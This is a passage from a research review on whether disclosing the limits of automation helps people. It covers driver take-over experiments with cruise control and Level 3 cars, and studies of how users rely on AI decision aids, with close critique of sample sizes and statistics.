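Micro-worlds suit this question because the experimenter builds the system and so knows its limits. A carmaker can state the maximum braking force of a cruise control, but when a camera loses the lane markings depends on rain, glare and worn paint. In a simulation, researchers can place one task just inside the actual limit and another just outside it, assign people to notices at random, and allow failures that could kill someone on a road. They can also see what a participant looked at before accepting a diagnosis. This allowed the Berlin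 researchers to separate people who never checked from people who checked and missed the error.

The same control makes the results hard to apply to consumer products. In the Berlin experiments, a researcher warned paid participants on the day of the test, whereas the Tesla driver in the Culver City crash had never opened the manual. If most students who had been warned that day missed the first silent failure, a sentence in a manual seems unlikely to do better by itself.

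The students had also learned to find faults without the aid, and they could check its diagnosis against the readings with a click. Drivers can make a similar check when they can see a stopped queue through the windshield. Patients using a medical decision aid often have nothing to check its answer against, and they can't work out the right answer just from knowing that the aid can be wrong.

Failures were also common. The aid in the 2008 experiment mishandled 3 of 14 faults in 100 minutes, and the students' behaviour changed after the first failure. Users of a driver-assistance system that failed that often would quickly learn its limits or switch it off. If a system fails once in several thousand trips, most users will never see a failure, and they can learn about its limits only from a notice, a training exercise or other people. For such products, the most important comparison is therefore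 Itoh, Inahashi and Tanaka's, between different descriptions of a limit, even though the Berlin experiments are much better documented.

A laboratory setting can distort the result in either direction. A participant who pushes a simulated plant past its designed limit loses little and learns something, so the first group in the 2003 experiment may have explored more than drivers would. But participants also expect a laboratory task to contain a trap, so they may be more watchful than drivers on their way home from work. Even for the driving simulator, which is far more realistic than a process-control task, Itoh left open whether the same overtrust occurs on real roads. The simulator's cruise control gave no alert at maximum braking, though real ones may.

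The use of students is perhaps a smaller problem, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, finds that experts as well as beginners tend to follow faulty decision aids. The review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent this tendency, though the 2010 experiment shows that experience of a failure can reduce it. The review also finds that people neglect to monitor automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and the Berlin simulations included such tasks.

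Itoh reports in a project summary that trained people can overtrust automation too, but that professionals check one another's work, which keeps the overtrust from doing damage. Students and consumers usually lack this protection. Car users vary widely in skill and knowledge, and Itoh concludes that their cars need engineered safeguards against overtrust.

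## Do drivers rely less when told what the car cannot handle?

In Itoh's simulator, twelve drivers followed another car on an expressway for about an hour a day over four days, a more familiar task than running a simulated plant. They received something close to a general warning about hard braking and no warning about stopped cars.

Each driver met 37 gentle slowdowns from 100 km/h, which the system handled until the car was down to 5 km/h, and only seven hard ones, which it could not handle. Over the four days, most drivers braked later and later in the gentle slowdowns. Two never relied on the system and braked as soon as the car ahead slowed.

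Three drivers crashed in the hard slowdowns. A fourth crashed at the end of the last day, after a 20-minute drive, when the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stopped queue. Video showed all four drivers were awake and looking at the road. The driver who hit the queue had expected the system to slow the car at least a little. That driver had braked later and later in the hard slowdowns without a crash or a near miss, which fits the ripple effect.

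Itoh had no better-informed group for comparison, but a second group of 12 drivers would have given little evidence about whether better information reduces crashes. One crash among 12 drivers in that final run is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 38%. If the true rate is 8% and a notice halves it, an experimenter would need roughly 500 drivers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Simulator studies are far smaller, so most of them also measure other outcomes, such as how soon drivers take over.

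### Naming the trigger and giving the reason

Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, tested the effect of giving reasons in a simulated Level 3 car. A Level 3 car drives itself, and the driver does not have to watch the road but must take control when the car issues a take-over request. The 45 participants were 22 to 28 years old and had never used an automated driving system.

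Everyone first read a manual that said the system could not handle curves with a radius under 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. The manual also listed limits that never came up in the experiment, such as icy roads and tunnel entrances, so that the two important ones would not stand out.

Participants then went through 13 drives. In eight, the car reached one of its limits and issued a request to take over, four times for a sharp curve and four times for thick fog. The other five stayed within the limits, though some resembled the drives that did not, such as one with a slight curve in thin fog. One group of 15 heard only "Take over!" Another 15 also heard the trigger, as in "Sharp curve, take over!" The last 15 heard the trigger and then, five seconds after they had switched the system back on, a ten-second explanation. After thick fog, they heard that the system has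 difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is 40 metres or less.

On the fourteenth drive, in clear weather, the system switched itself off on a curve with a radius of 150 metres and failed to ask the driver to take over. A driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about a second and a half later.

| | Plain request | Trigger named | Trigger and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median comprehension score (of 13) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
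| Took over before the system switched off (of 15) | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Collided (of 15) | 7 | 6 | 1 |

For the collisions, Matsuo and colleagues report p = 0.044, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about 4% of the time. But that p-value is for any difference among the three groups. The effect of adding a reason is the difference between the last two columns, six collisions against one, which gives p = 0.08 when tested separately. The take-over times show a similar pattern. Drivers who heard the reason took over significantly earlier than those who heard the plain request (p = 0.005), but not significantly earlier than those who heard only the trigger (p = 0.070). The explanation probably helped, but with 15 drivers in a group, the experiment falls just short of showing that it did more than the trigger.

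Naming the trigger without the reason raised the median comprehension score by three points but hardly changed what drivers did. Five drivers took over in time, compared with four, and six crashed, compared with seven. Across all 45 drivers, those with higher scores tended to take over earlier, but the correlation was modest (0.35).

The comprehension test was also fairly easy to pass without understanding much. Drivers went through a list of the 13 drives and said whether the system could handle each one. The list described curves as sharp or slight and fog as thick or thin, so anyone who remembered "sharp curve" and "thick fog" could get full marks without knowing either number or any reason. General suspicion of the system cannot explain the high scores, because the system could handle five of the 13 drives, and a driver who answered "no" every time would have scored 8.

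A bigger problem is that the explanation repeated the numerical limit as well as giving a reason. By the final drive, those 15 drivers had heard "230 metres" and "40 metres" four times each, while the others had seen the figures only in the manual. Road signs in the simulator showed how tight each curve was, so a driver who remembered the 230 figure could tell from the sign, without knowing the reason, that the system would fail. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a fourth group that heard the number again at the same moment but was given no reason.

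The experiment also had no group without the manual, so it can't show how much the manual helped. But reading the exact limit wasn't enough to prevent crashes. Seven of the 15 drivers who had only the manual and a plain request crashed within about two hours of reading the manual, although they had no other task to distract them. They may have been relying on the request as much as on the car, since the request had come every time they needed it.

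Two earlier experiments that Matsuo and colleagues describe suggest that a message's content matters more than its length. Wright and colleagues (2018) found that young drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after a bare instruction to take over. The longer "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians" was less effective than the short cue. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) had a simulated car explain each take-over request 14 seconds after issuing it. The explanation gave the cause of the request but not the system limitation behind it, and it did not change drivers' trust or acceptance. Drivers felt that they understood the system better, but the researchers did not test whether they did. The explanations may therefore have given drivers a false sense of mastery, which some people worry explanations can do.

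### Describing a limit by function or by scene

Matsuo's drivers heard the situation first and the reason afterwards. A notice can also describe what the system cannot do and leave drivers to work out the situations. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020), in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, compared that approach with describing the scene on the road. The table paraphrases the two versions.

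| Problem | Described by function | Described by scene |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | The system does not work when it cannot sense the lane lines. | Deep fog makes it hard to see. |
| Obstacles | The system cannot recognise static objects on the road. | Objects on the road have closed a lane. |
| Junctions | The system cannot change lanes by itself. | The car is approaching an expressway junction. |

The participants had an average age of 56 and had never used driving automation. They formed four groups of 24, because the researchers also varied how explicitly they warned that the system might fail to issue an alert. Drivers who had read about scenes intervened safely 95% of the time and took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 88% and 2.3 seconds for those who had read about functions. Glance behaviour and interviews also suggested that drivers given both the functional description and the explicit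 warning about missing alerts tended to rely too much on the system.

The researchers seem to have expected a different result. Itoh's slides on what appears to be the same experiment, *Effects of system information on drivers' behavior in transition*, list the hypotheses. People who understood a function would be able to apply that understanding to new situations, at least if they were young, while people who had learned scenes would cope with those scenes but not with similar ones. These hypotheses reflect the argument that reasons help users infer cases that a notice doesn't list. To test it, the experiment also exposed drivers who had read about fog to worn lane markings and heavy snow, which neither description mentioned.

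Itoh concludes instead that ordinary drivers who know only that the system needs to see the lane lines find it hard to picture when they will need to step in. To use that fact, a driver has to think of what can hide lane lines, notice it on the road and realize in time that they need to take over. The scene description lets drivers skip most of these steps. According to the slides, however, many drivers failed to respond properly when there were pylons in their lane and the system gave no alert, whichever description they had read.

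These results are evidence against giving drivers a reason instead of a situation, but weaker evidence about giving both. The functional description of the fog problem included part of a causal explanation, that the system needs to sense the lane lines, but didn't mention fog. No group read a full explanation, such as "does not work in thick fog, because the camera cannot see the lane lines".

It may also matter whether a warning describes the system or the driver's role. In another experiment reported in Itoh's slides, some drivers were told that the system might malfunction during use, and others that they might have to take over driving. Each of the four groups had 22 or 23 people, most of them young. When the system failed with no visible cause on the road, the drivers told they might have to take over took hold of the wheel more than a second sooner. At 100 km/h, a car travels about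 28 metres in a second. Neither warning gave a reason, but the more effective one told drivers what they would have to do, as did the labels in Smith's computer experiment that listed the steps to follow.

### Drivers who learned the limits and drivers who did not

The experiments above mostly compare one notice with another. *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?* (Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki, 2021) included people who received no notice. A hundred drivers with no experience of automated driving used a simulated Level 3 car while doing a side task. There were five groups of 20, half of them older drivers. Each group after the first learned everything the group above it in the table did, plus one more thing.

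| Group | What it learned in addition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system drives automatically on expressways. |
| 2 | In some situations the driver needs to take over. |
| 3 | What the take-over request looks like |
| 4 | Some examples of these situations, such as approaching the exit |
| 5 | All the take-over situations in the experiment |

Explaining the take-over request cut drivers' average response time to the first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds. Describing typical situations raised the rate of successful take-overs from 55% to 95%. None of these descriptions seems to have included a reason for the car's limits, so telling drivers about specific limits can evidently improve their behaviour without one.

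The drivers in group 4 also did better than those in group 5, even in critical situations and in situations nobody had explained to them. A few well-chosen examples apparently worked better than a complete list, which counts against long lists such as the one in Kia's manual. The result is also a reason to doubt that drivers simply matched the road to a memorised list, because then the group with the longest list should have done best.

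Some of the early benefit may have come from knowing what was about to happen, because one of the examples resembled the first event in the experiment, in which the system stopped working at a junction. The car also alerted drivers when they needed to take over, and drivers who respond quickly to an alert may still leave a system in control for too long without one.

SIP-adus' *Human Factor / Experimental Demonstration / HMI*, a progress report for 2017 from a Japanese research programme on automated driving, describes a smaller experiment on that case. Thirty drivers with an average age of 68 supervised a simulated car with their hands off the wheel. The system missed some obstacles, and half of the drivers had been told about specific situations in which it would miss a hazard.

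| Obstacle | Crashed: told about such scenes | Crashed: not told |
|---|---|---|
| Pylon | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Cardboard box | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Stopped vehicle | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Of the driving experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing the effect of telling drivers a limit without the reason for it. One group was told the limit and the other was not, the report doesn't mention drivers being given reasons, and the outcome measured was whether they crashed. The informed drivers also intervened significantly sooner. SIP-adus adds that they responded better to hazards they had not been told about, which again suggests that the effect of a few examples can carry over to other cases.

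The report gives totals of 1 crash in 60 and 8 in 60, with p = 0.014, but the rows add up to 2 in 45 and 8 in 45. A test on the rows gives p = 0.04, and even that treats one driver's encounters with three obstacles as if they involved three different drivers. All of the benefit came from the pylon and the cardboard box. The informed group did no better with the stopped vehicle, the obstacle that carmakers' manuals mention most often, perhaps because it is large enough that drivers brake for it whatever they have read. The experiment also didn't measure how often informed drivers took over unnecessarily, so the notice may just have made them warier of everything.

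### From the simulator to the test track

The benefit of examples also appeared in real cars. *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles* (Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues, 2021) reports two test-track experiments, one with 32 drivers (average age 37) and one with 24 (average age 71). In each, some drivers knew only that they might occasionally have to take control. The others had also learned what the alerts looked and sounded like and heard examples of situations that would trigger them. More of the better-informed drivers took over successfully at every takeover request in both experiments. Because they had received both kinds of information, some of their advantage may have come from recognising the alert.

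SIP-adus tested the effect of examples separately on a test course, using a Tesla Model S and 40 drivers aged 20 to 60. All the drivers knew what the alert meant, and some had also heard examples of situations in which they would need to step in. Everyone took over properly, but this time the drivers who had heard examples were slower. Nothing on the road explained the request to take over, and the researchers suggest that these drivers lost time wondering why the car had issued it.

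That result and Matsuo's could have the same explanation. A driver who knows that requests have causes will look for one. This helps when the cause is a sharp curve that the car names aloud, but hinders when the driver cannot find a cause. A list of situations is therefore more useful for limits that a driver can see coming than for faults inside the system.

### When drivers know the limit and still don't act

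Not every study has found that information helps. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (*Should I take over?*, 2019) showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car driving through a city. One group had received specific information, like that in owner's manuals, about what the system could and could not do, while the other had received none. Participants pressed a button when they thought the car could no longer handle the situation.

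Some of the videos required a take-over and others did not, so the experiment could detect both over-reliance and needless intervention. The information didn't appear to help people make the right decision in either case, and their understanding of the system didn't seem to change much. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. City driving may also be a harder test than expressway driving, because a driver has to recognise the relevant limit while many other things are happening.

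Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that drivers may need help inside the car, suited to the situation. Another option is to teach them better beforehand. *Is text-based user manual enough?* (2023) compared a written manual with video and interactive guides in a simulator. It concludes that showing people examples of use and letting them practise has particular potential for building their knowledge. Matsuo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ebnali and colleagues (2019) in which people who had trained in a simulator were best at judging whether a take-over was necessary.

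Drivers can fail to act even when they know the car's limits and are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The researchers explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility beforehand, and reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking at the object.

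That is 28%. One of Itoh's twelve drivers hit the queue in a similar situation, but the two rates are not comparable because the cars, obstacles and warnings differed. Victor and colleagues' drivers had more information than Itoh's, yet they failed in a similar way. They saw the obstacle and apparently expected the car to deal with it. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car may have outweighed what they had learned beforehand. Without an equally large group of uninformed drivers, nobody can tell how many more would have crashed if the researchers had not explained the limits.

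### How long the knowledge lasts

In most of these experiments, drivers learned about a limit and encountered it on the same day, but an owner may read the manual in the first week and come up behind stopped traffic two years later. *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) followed 51 people who drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times in six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the cruise control, another had read a description that left out its problems, and a third had read about problems that never occurred.

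With experience, the beliefs of all three groups moved towards the correct description. But drivers tended to forget problems they had read about and never met. This is harmless, and even useful, when the problem is imaginary. Drivers will also forget a real limit that they meet only once in several years, and nothing will alert them that they have forgotten it. They are therefore most likely to forget the limits they most need to be told about, because experience won't teach them those limits in time.

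Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki also looked at repeated take-overs. The informed drivers' advantage shrank but did not disappear. Matsuo and colleagues interpret this as forgetting and argue from it that the lesson should be repeated in the car. But the gap would also shrink if uninformed drivers learned from each request, even if the informed drivers remembered everything. Itoh's slides on the experiment show that practice improved the success rate in some of the groups, though less for older drivers. They also show that drivers coped well with a closed lane the second time they met it, including those who had learned about every situation in advance. Both forgetting and learning may have played a part. The distinction matters for a product because uninformed drivers can catch up this way only if they meet the limit safely several times, and few owners will do that with a stopped queue at motorway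 speed.

Matsuo's spoken explanation avoids part of the problem because drivers hear it again each time the car issues a request. But it can't remind them of a limit that the car fails to detect. For example, a cruise control that doesn't respond to a stopped car issues no request, so the driver hears no explanation.

A display that shows what the car has detected could help with those limits, because the driver could see when an obstacle ahead was missing from the screen. SIP-adus tried this with 60 drivers aged 60 or over, in four groups of 15. One group saw the objects the system had detected, one saw what it was about to do, one saw both, and one saw an ordinary display. Showing both seemed to make drivers more aware of hazards the system had failed to detect, but the effect was small. The researchers drew no conclusion and thought the groups might have been too small.

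### What owners know

Carmakers intend their notices to teach owners the main limits of these systems, but the surveys and user studies that Itoh cites suggest that many owners did not know those limits. Dickie and Boyle (2009) found that many drivers did not know that adaptive cruise control ignores stopped vehicles. Larsson (2011) found that people who used the system in their own driving did not understand its limits well enough. In a simulator experiment by Nilsson (1995), some drivers failed to step in as they approached a stopped queue because they believed that the cruise control could handle it.

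These studies describe early users of a simpler system, and many newer cars do brake for some stopped vehicles. That could ease the problem, because the limit matters less often, or worsen it, because the limit is harder to state and to learn. Drivers now have to know which stopped vehicles the car will brake for and at what speeds. Such studies also don't show whether a notice failed to inform the drivers who read it or whether nobody read it. Smith cites a survey in which many drivers had not read their car's manual, which suggests that unread notices account for a good part of the ignorance.

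In the most recent of these surveys, the public also knew little about driving automation in general. In 2016, the Japanese researchers asked 2,084 members of the public whether they knew the term "levels of automated driving". SIP-adus reports that 45% had never heard of it and only 5% thought they understood it correctly. The results barely changed in a second survey, of 1,009 people, a year later. The researchers concluded that it is pointless to tell people a system's level and expect them to work out what it cannot do.

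## Does it help to say exactly where or how often a decision aid fails?

Carmakers know why a cruise control ignores stopped cars, even when the manual omits the reason, but makers of AI decision aids often don't know why their systems fail. For these systems, a limit without a reason may be all that anyone can disclose. An image classifier, for example, learns from examples, and its developers may discover only by testing it that it confuses clouds with glaciers. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, point out that developers often can't simply fix such a fault, because retraining needs data that may be hard to get and can cause new errors elsewhere.

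A decision aid's limits are also less clear-cut than a car's. A classifier might be right 95% of the time on most images but 20% on one kind of image. Its maker can tell users where it fails, how often, or both.

### Marking the cases an AI tends to get wrong

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person labelled 30 items in one of three tasks. Some worked alone, and some saw an AI's answer to each item. Others saw the AI's answer to each item and, when the item belonged to one of two groups on which the AI was weak, a short description of its accuracy.

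| Task | Weak spot where the AI was right 2 times in 5 | Weak spot where the AI was right 1 time in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review real or fake? | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| What does this satellite image show? | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Which bird is this? | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

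The descriptions stated, for example, that the model was "20% accurate for this type of instance" or that it confused two classes 80% of the time, without giving a cause. Ten of the 30 items had a description, and the AI was right on 19 of the other 20. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers to fix these rates.

| | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with descriptions, compared with no AI | 6 to 22 points more accurate | No significant difference | 0 to 16 points more accurate |
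| AI with descriptions, compared with AI alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Same comparison, marked items only | No significant difference | No significant difference | More accurate on woodpeckers |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The top row combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the descriptions, so its apparent gains in two of the three tasks don't show that the descriptions helped. The middle row isolates the effect of the descriptions, and its overall gain could be due to chance in every task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, credits the experiment with better checking and more appropriate reliance in all three domains, which is more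 than the experiment supports.

The woodpecker task provides the clearest evidence that telling people about an AI's limits can help even without explaining the reason for them. People who saw only the AI's answer identified the birds less accurately than people with no AI, because its wrong advice misled them. People who also saw a description of where the AI fails did about as well as those working alone. People could tell the two woodpeckers apart, but they tended to accept the AI's answer when they didn't have the description.

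The other tasks suggest why this didn't happen more often. People working alone labelled about 90% of the satellite images correctly, and they noticed the AI's mistakes without help. With the hotel reviews they were right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, so when they learned that the AI was probably wrong, their own judgment was little help. A description seems to help most when users have an ability they would not otherwise use.

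The descriptions changed how people behaved on the woodpeckers, but they did not measurably change how much people reported trusting the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again.

### Why a good hint can go to waste

People judging the hotel reviews did have one good option. A review is either real or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Here is what three strategies would score, assuming that people's own judgement is right 56% of the time on the marked reviews too:

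| Strategy | Expected correct answers (of 30) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 22 | 73% |
| Follow it on unmarked reviews, use own judgement on marked ones | 24.6 | 82% |
| Follow it on unmarked reviews, reverse it on marked ones | 26 | 87% |

People who saw the descriptions scored roughly 70%, below even the simplest strategy. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions weren't actionable enough, because people didn't know whether to override the AI even when it was likely to be wrong. A sentence such as "the opposite answer is usually right for reviews like this", which still doesn't say why the AI fails, might have worked better.

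Compared with people who had no AI, those with the AI alone were about 13 points more accurate on unmarked reviews, and those who also had descriptions were about 20 points more accurate. The difference between the two groups with the AI wasn't significant, but Cabrera and colleagues think that confining the AI's errors to a few known places made it seem more dependable everywhere else. This is plausible, and the extra reliance would have been justified in this experiment, since the AI was nearly always right on unmarked reviews.

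In a real product, the list of disclosed weak spots might be incomplete. If users take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, disclosing some weak spots makes any that the developers missed more dangerous. The same could happen with a car manual that lists forty limits but leaves one out.

The experiment may have exaggerated the benefit of the descriptions, because the researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate when it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. The descriptions partly corrected this overstatement, so they might help less when the maker has already given users an accurate overall figure.

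### Teaching the weak spots in advance

Cabrera's participants didn't have to remember or recognise the weak spots, because the software marked each one as it came up. Someone who learns about them beforehand has to do both. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, cite an earlier experiment in which people worked out for themselves where a simulated AI failed. Only half described the weak areas accurately, and that half performed significantly better.

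Mozannar and colleagues used software to find the areas where people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each area in words. They taught people these descriptions before the task. The lesson raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no lesson when people had to spot traffic lights in noisy road images, but it had no effect when they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Displaying advice on whether to use the AI, without the lesson, made performance worse, so a well-timed message doesn't necessarily help.

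Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lesson failed with the language model. In their version of the method, users learn rules such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable", which is a limit-only disclosure. To decide which rules are worth teaching, they use two measures:

coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern ÷ all its errors

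error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them on fractions, where it also gives 60 right answers. The coverage is 30% and the error ratio is 0.5, the lowest that Stringham and colleagues counted as worth teaching.

In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five skills met this standard for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill met it for the stronger GPT-4o, so even a user who learned that rule perfectly and solved every such problem without help would avoid only 11.2% of the model's errors. A user who learned the five rules for GPT-3.5 and then switched to GPT-4o would avoid the model on at least four skills that no longer met the standard, so an outdated disclosure can cause under-reliance.

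The patterns were also hard to find with software. One method, which simply prompted a language model to describe them, came close to recovering the known ones, but the method Mozannar and colleagues had used did not. Their participants may have learned inaccurate rules, in which case the experiment is weak evidence of what accurate ones would do.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues used a different measure of success, which was whether people could predict when the model would fail. Teaching improved these predictions, but the benefit did not appear in the combined accuracy of people and model. Someone who knows that the model is bad at a kind of problem may not be any better at it themselves.

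A rule to avoid a system is good advice only for people with something better to use. In the fractions example, the model gets 60 of the 90 problems right. A user who follows the rule and works without the model gets 81 right if they can solve 90% of the problems, a gain of 21. A user who can solve only half gets 45, a loss of 15. Both have stopped over-relying on the model, but the second would have done better to ignore the rule, unless they had a calculator or a colleague to help.

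### What an error rate leaves the user to work out

Stating how often a system fails is simpler than describing where, but users can't always apply the number directly. For example, a device on a soldier's rifle can signal transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets. If the device gets no reply, the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Suppose that 10% of transponders fail to reply and that 80 of every 100 people the soldier aims at are friends. Then 8 friends and 20 enemies give no reply, so 29% of those 28 targets are friends. A soldier who knows the 10% figure could easily mistake it for the chance that a target who doesn't reply is a friend, which is almost three times as high.

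Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested the effect of disclosing an error rate in a related military task. Seventy people, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, using an aid that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The aid had two settings, both correct on 83 of 100 images.

| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
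|---|---|---|
| False alarms (of 50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines (of 50 images with one) | 11 | 5 |
| Chance that a box marks a real mine | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that an image with no box is clear | 80% | 88% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. They show that when the setting changes from low to high, a user should trust the boxes a little less and their absence a little more.

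Everyone used both settings, but only half the participants knew which one was on and how many false alarms to expect. The uninformed half reported more mines when the aid raised more alarms. The informed half reported mines about as readily in both settings, which suggests that they discounted the extra alarms. They also trusted the aid more, despite knowing about its mistakes. This fits earlier research that Knocton and colleagues cite, in which operators who knew an aid's reliability trusted and relied on it more appropriately.

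But knowing the rate didn't make people better at telling mines from other objects. The aid may have left little room for improvement. After practice, people were 84% accurate without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it.

The wording of the disclosure also shows how easily an error rate can mislead. For the high setting, participants were told to expect a false alarm on 24% of trials. The aid actually gave 12 false alarms, which were 24% of the images without a mine, 12% of all trials and 21% of the boxes. A maker who publishes "24% false alarms" has to say what the 24% is a share of. Even then, most users will need the last two rows of the table more than the first two.

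### A warning at the moment of choice

Even a number that needs no conversion may have little effect. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people fly a simulated drone along a road and check it for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could leave the inspection to the drone or study the photograph themselves. The instructions said that people inspecting by eye averaged 75% accuracy and that the drone was very reliable, though its reliability could vary with the weather. An indicator always displayed the drone's current reliability.

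For the first six checkpoints of the main run, the weather was good and the drone was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, with sound effects and poor visibility, and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. The indicator showed the drop. The best response was to switch to manual inspection, which people did with 86% accuracy even in the storm.

The 28 people who had only the indicator inspected 15% of checkpoints by eye before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that could be due to chance. If people in the other groups had been relying on the drone too much during the storm, they also received a cue just after choosing automatic inspection.

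| Cue | People | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Overall accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups with a cue inspected significantly more by eye once the storm began, but only the group shown the written message did so significantly more often than the group without cues. The message, "This choice might not be a good idea," is vaguer than most notices in this field and gives no limit, error rate or reason. But it referred to what the person had just done, and Okamura and Yamada suspect that the word "choice" helped people connect the warning with the alternative.

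Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. It was 72% with the written message and 60% with no cue, and this 12-point gap is about what the change in behaviour should produce. If people are right 86% of the time by eye and the drone is right 50% of the time, inspecting 22% of checkpoints by eye gives an accuracy of 58%, and inspecting 63% gives 73%. The experiment was probably too small to confirm a gain of that size.

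The result is limited evidence about timing because no group saw the same message at another moment. It might have worked just as well at the start of the storm. The groups were also unequal in size and may have differed in other ways, because 78 of the 194 participants failed to reach enough checkpoints, mostly because they steered the drone off course.

The cue also depended on information a real product may lack. The software could identify when the drone had become worse than its user because the researchers had set the drone's reliability and designed the photographs. Okamura and Yamada think developers could estimate both from sensor models and trial runs. But as with a take-over request, no cue can appear for a hazard the system fails to detect.

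### When disclosure makes people rely too little

Disclosing weaknesses can also lead people to reject advice they should take. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. People gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with the words that influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before a training exercise and ten after it, and the AI was right on eight of each ten.

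In the exercise, most participants "debugged" the AI on eight further reviews, four of which it had got wrong. They judged whether its answer was right, corrected its highlighting, and then learned what they had missed. The researchers hoped this would make people more discerning. A control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks and received no feedback.

| Among people who did the debugging | Before | After |
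|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |

People followed good advice less often and were no better at resisting bad advice. This is a worse result than in the first section's invented example, where Notice A at least reduced the number of wrong answers people followed.

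He and colleagues suggest that anchoring, the tendency to fix on an early piece of information and adjust too little afterwards, may be responsible. Someone who first sees an AI fail might go on underrating it. The experiment could test this because some participants debugged the AI's worst cases first and others its best cases first. When the worst came first, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer fell from 39% to 29%, and their accuracy fell from 68% to 63%. After the exercise, 14 of the 60 people who had seen the best cases first scored above 80% without simply copying the AI, compared with 9 of the 58 who had seen the worst first.

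These differences all point towards anchoring, but none of the comparisons between orders was statistically significant. The debugging groups also did not differ significantly from the control group, in which 11 of 57 people passed the same mark. The fall in accuracy may therefore have had little to do with debugging. People spent an average of 51 minutes on a study planned for 30, and some may just have been tired.

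If debugging did lower reliance, the reason may be simpler than anchoring. Participants learned whether the AI was right only on the eight debugged reviews, and it was wrong on four of them. They weren't told that it was right on 80% of the other twenty. A sensible person who had seen four failures in eight would trust the AI less, whatever order the reviews came in. Any list of an AI's mistakes carries this risk, because it doesn't show how often the AI succeeds. Mozannar and colleagues guarded against this by giving every participant a card showing the overall performance of both people and the AI.

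Participants also underrated the AI before the exercise began, guessing on average that it had been right on about six reviews in ten. Telling people about a system's weaknesses does not address the problem when they already trust it too little.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Disclosure | Who had to spot the risky case | When people received it | What they could do instead | Result |
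|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabrera: woodpeckers | Software | With the item | Look at the bird again | Fewer errors |
| Cabrera: hotel reviews | Software | With the item | Guess, or reverse the AI's answer | No clear gain on marked items |
| Mozannar: traffic lights | User | Before the task | Look at the image | Higher accuracy |
| Mozannar: exam questions | User | Before the task | Answer from their own knowledge | No effect |
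| Okamura: reliability indicator | User | Throughout | Inspect the photograph | Little change |
| Okamura: written message | Software | Just after a risky choice | Inspect the photograph | More manual inspection |
| He: debugging | User | Before the task | Guess | Less good advice taken |

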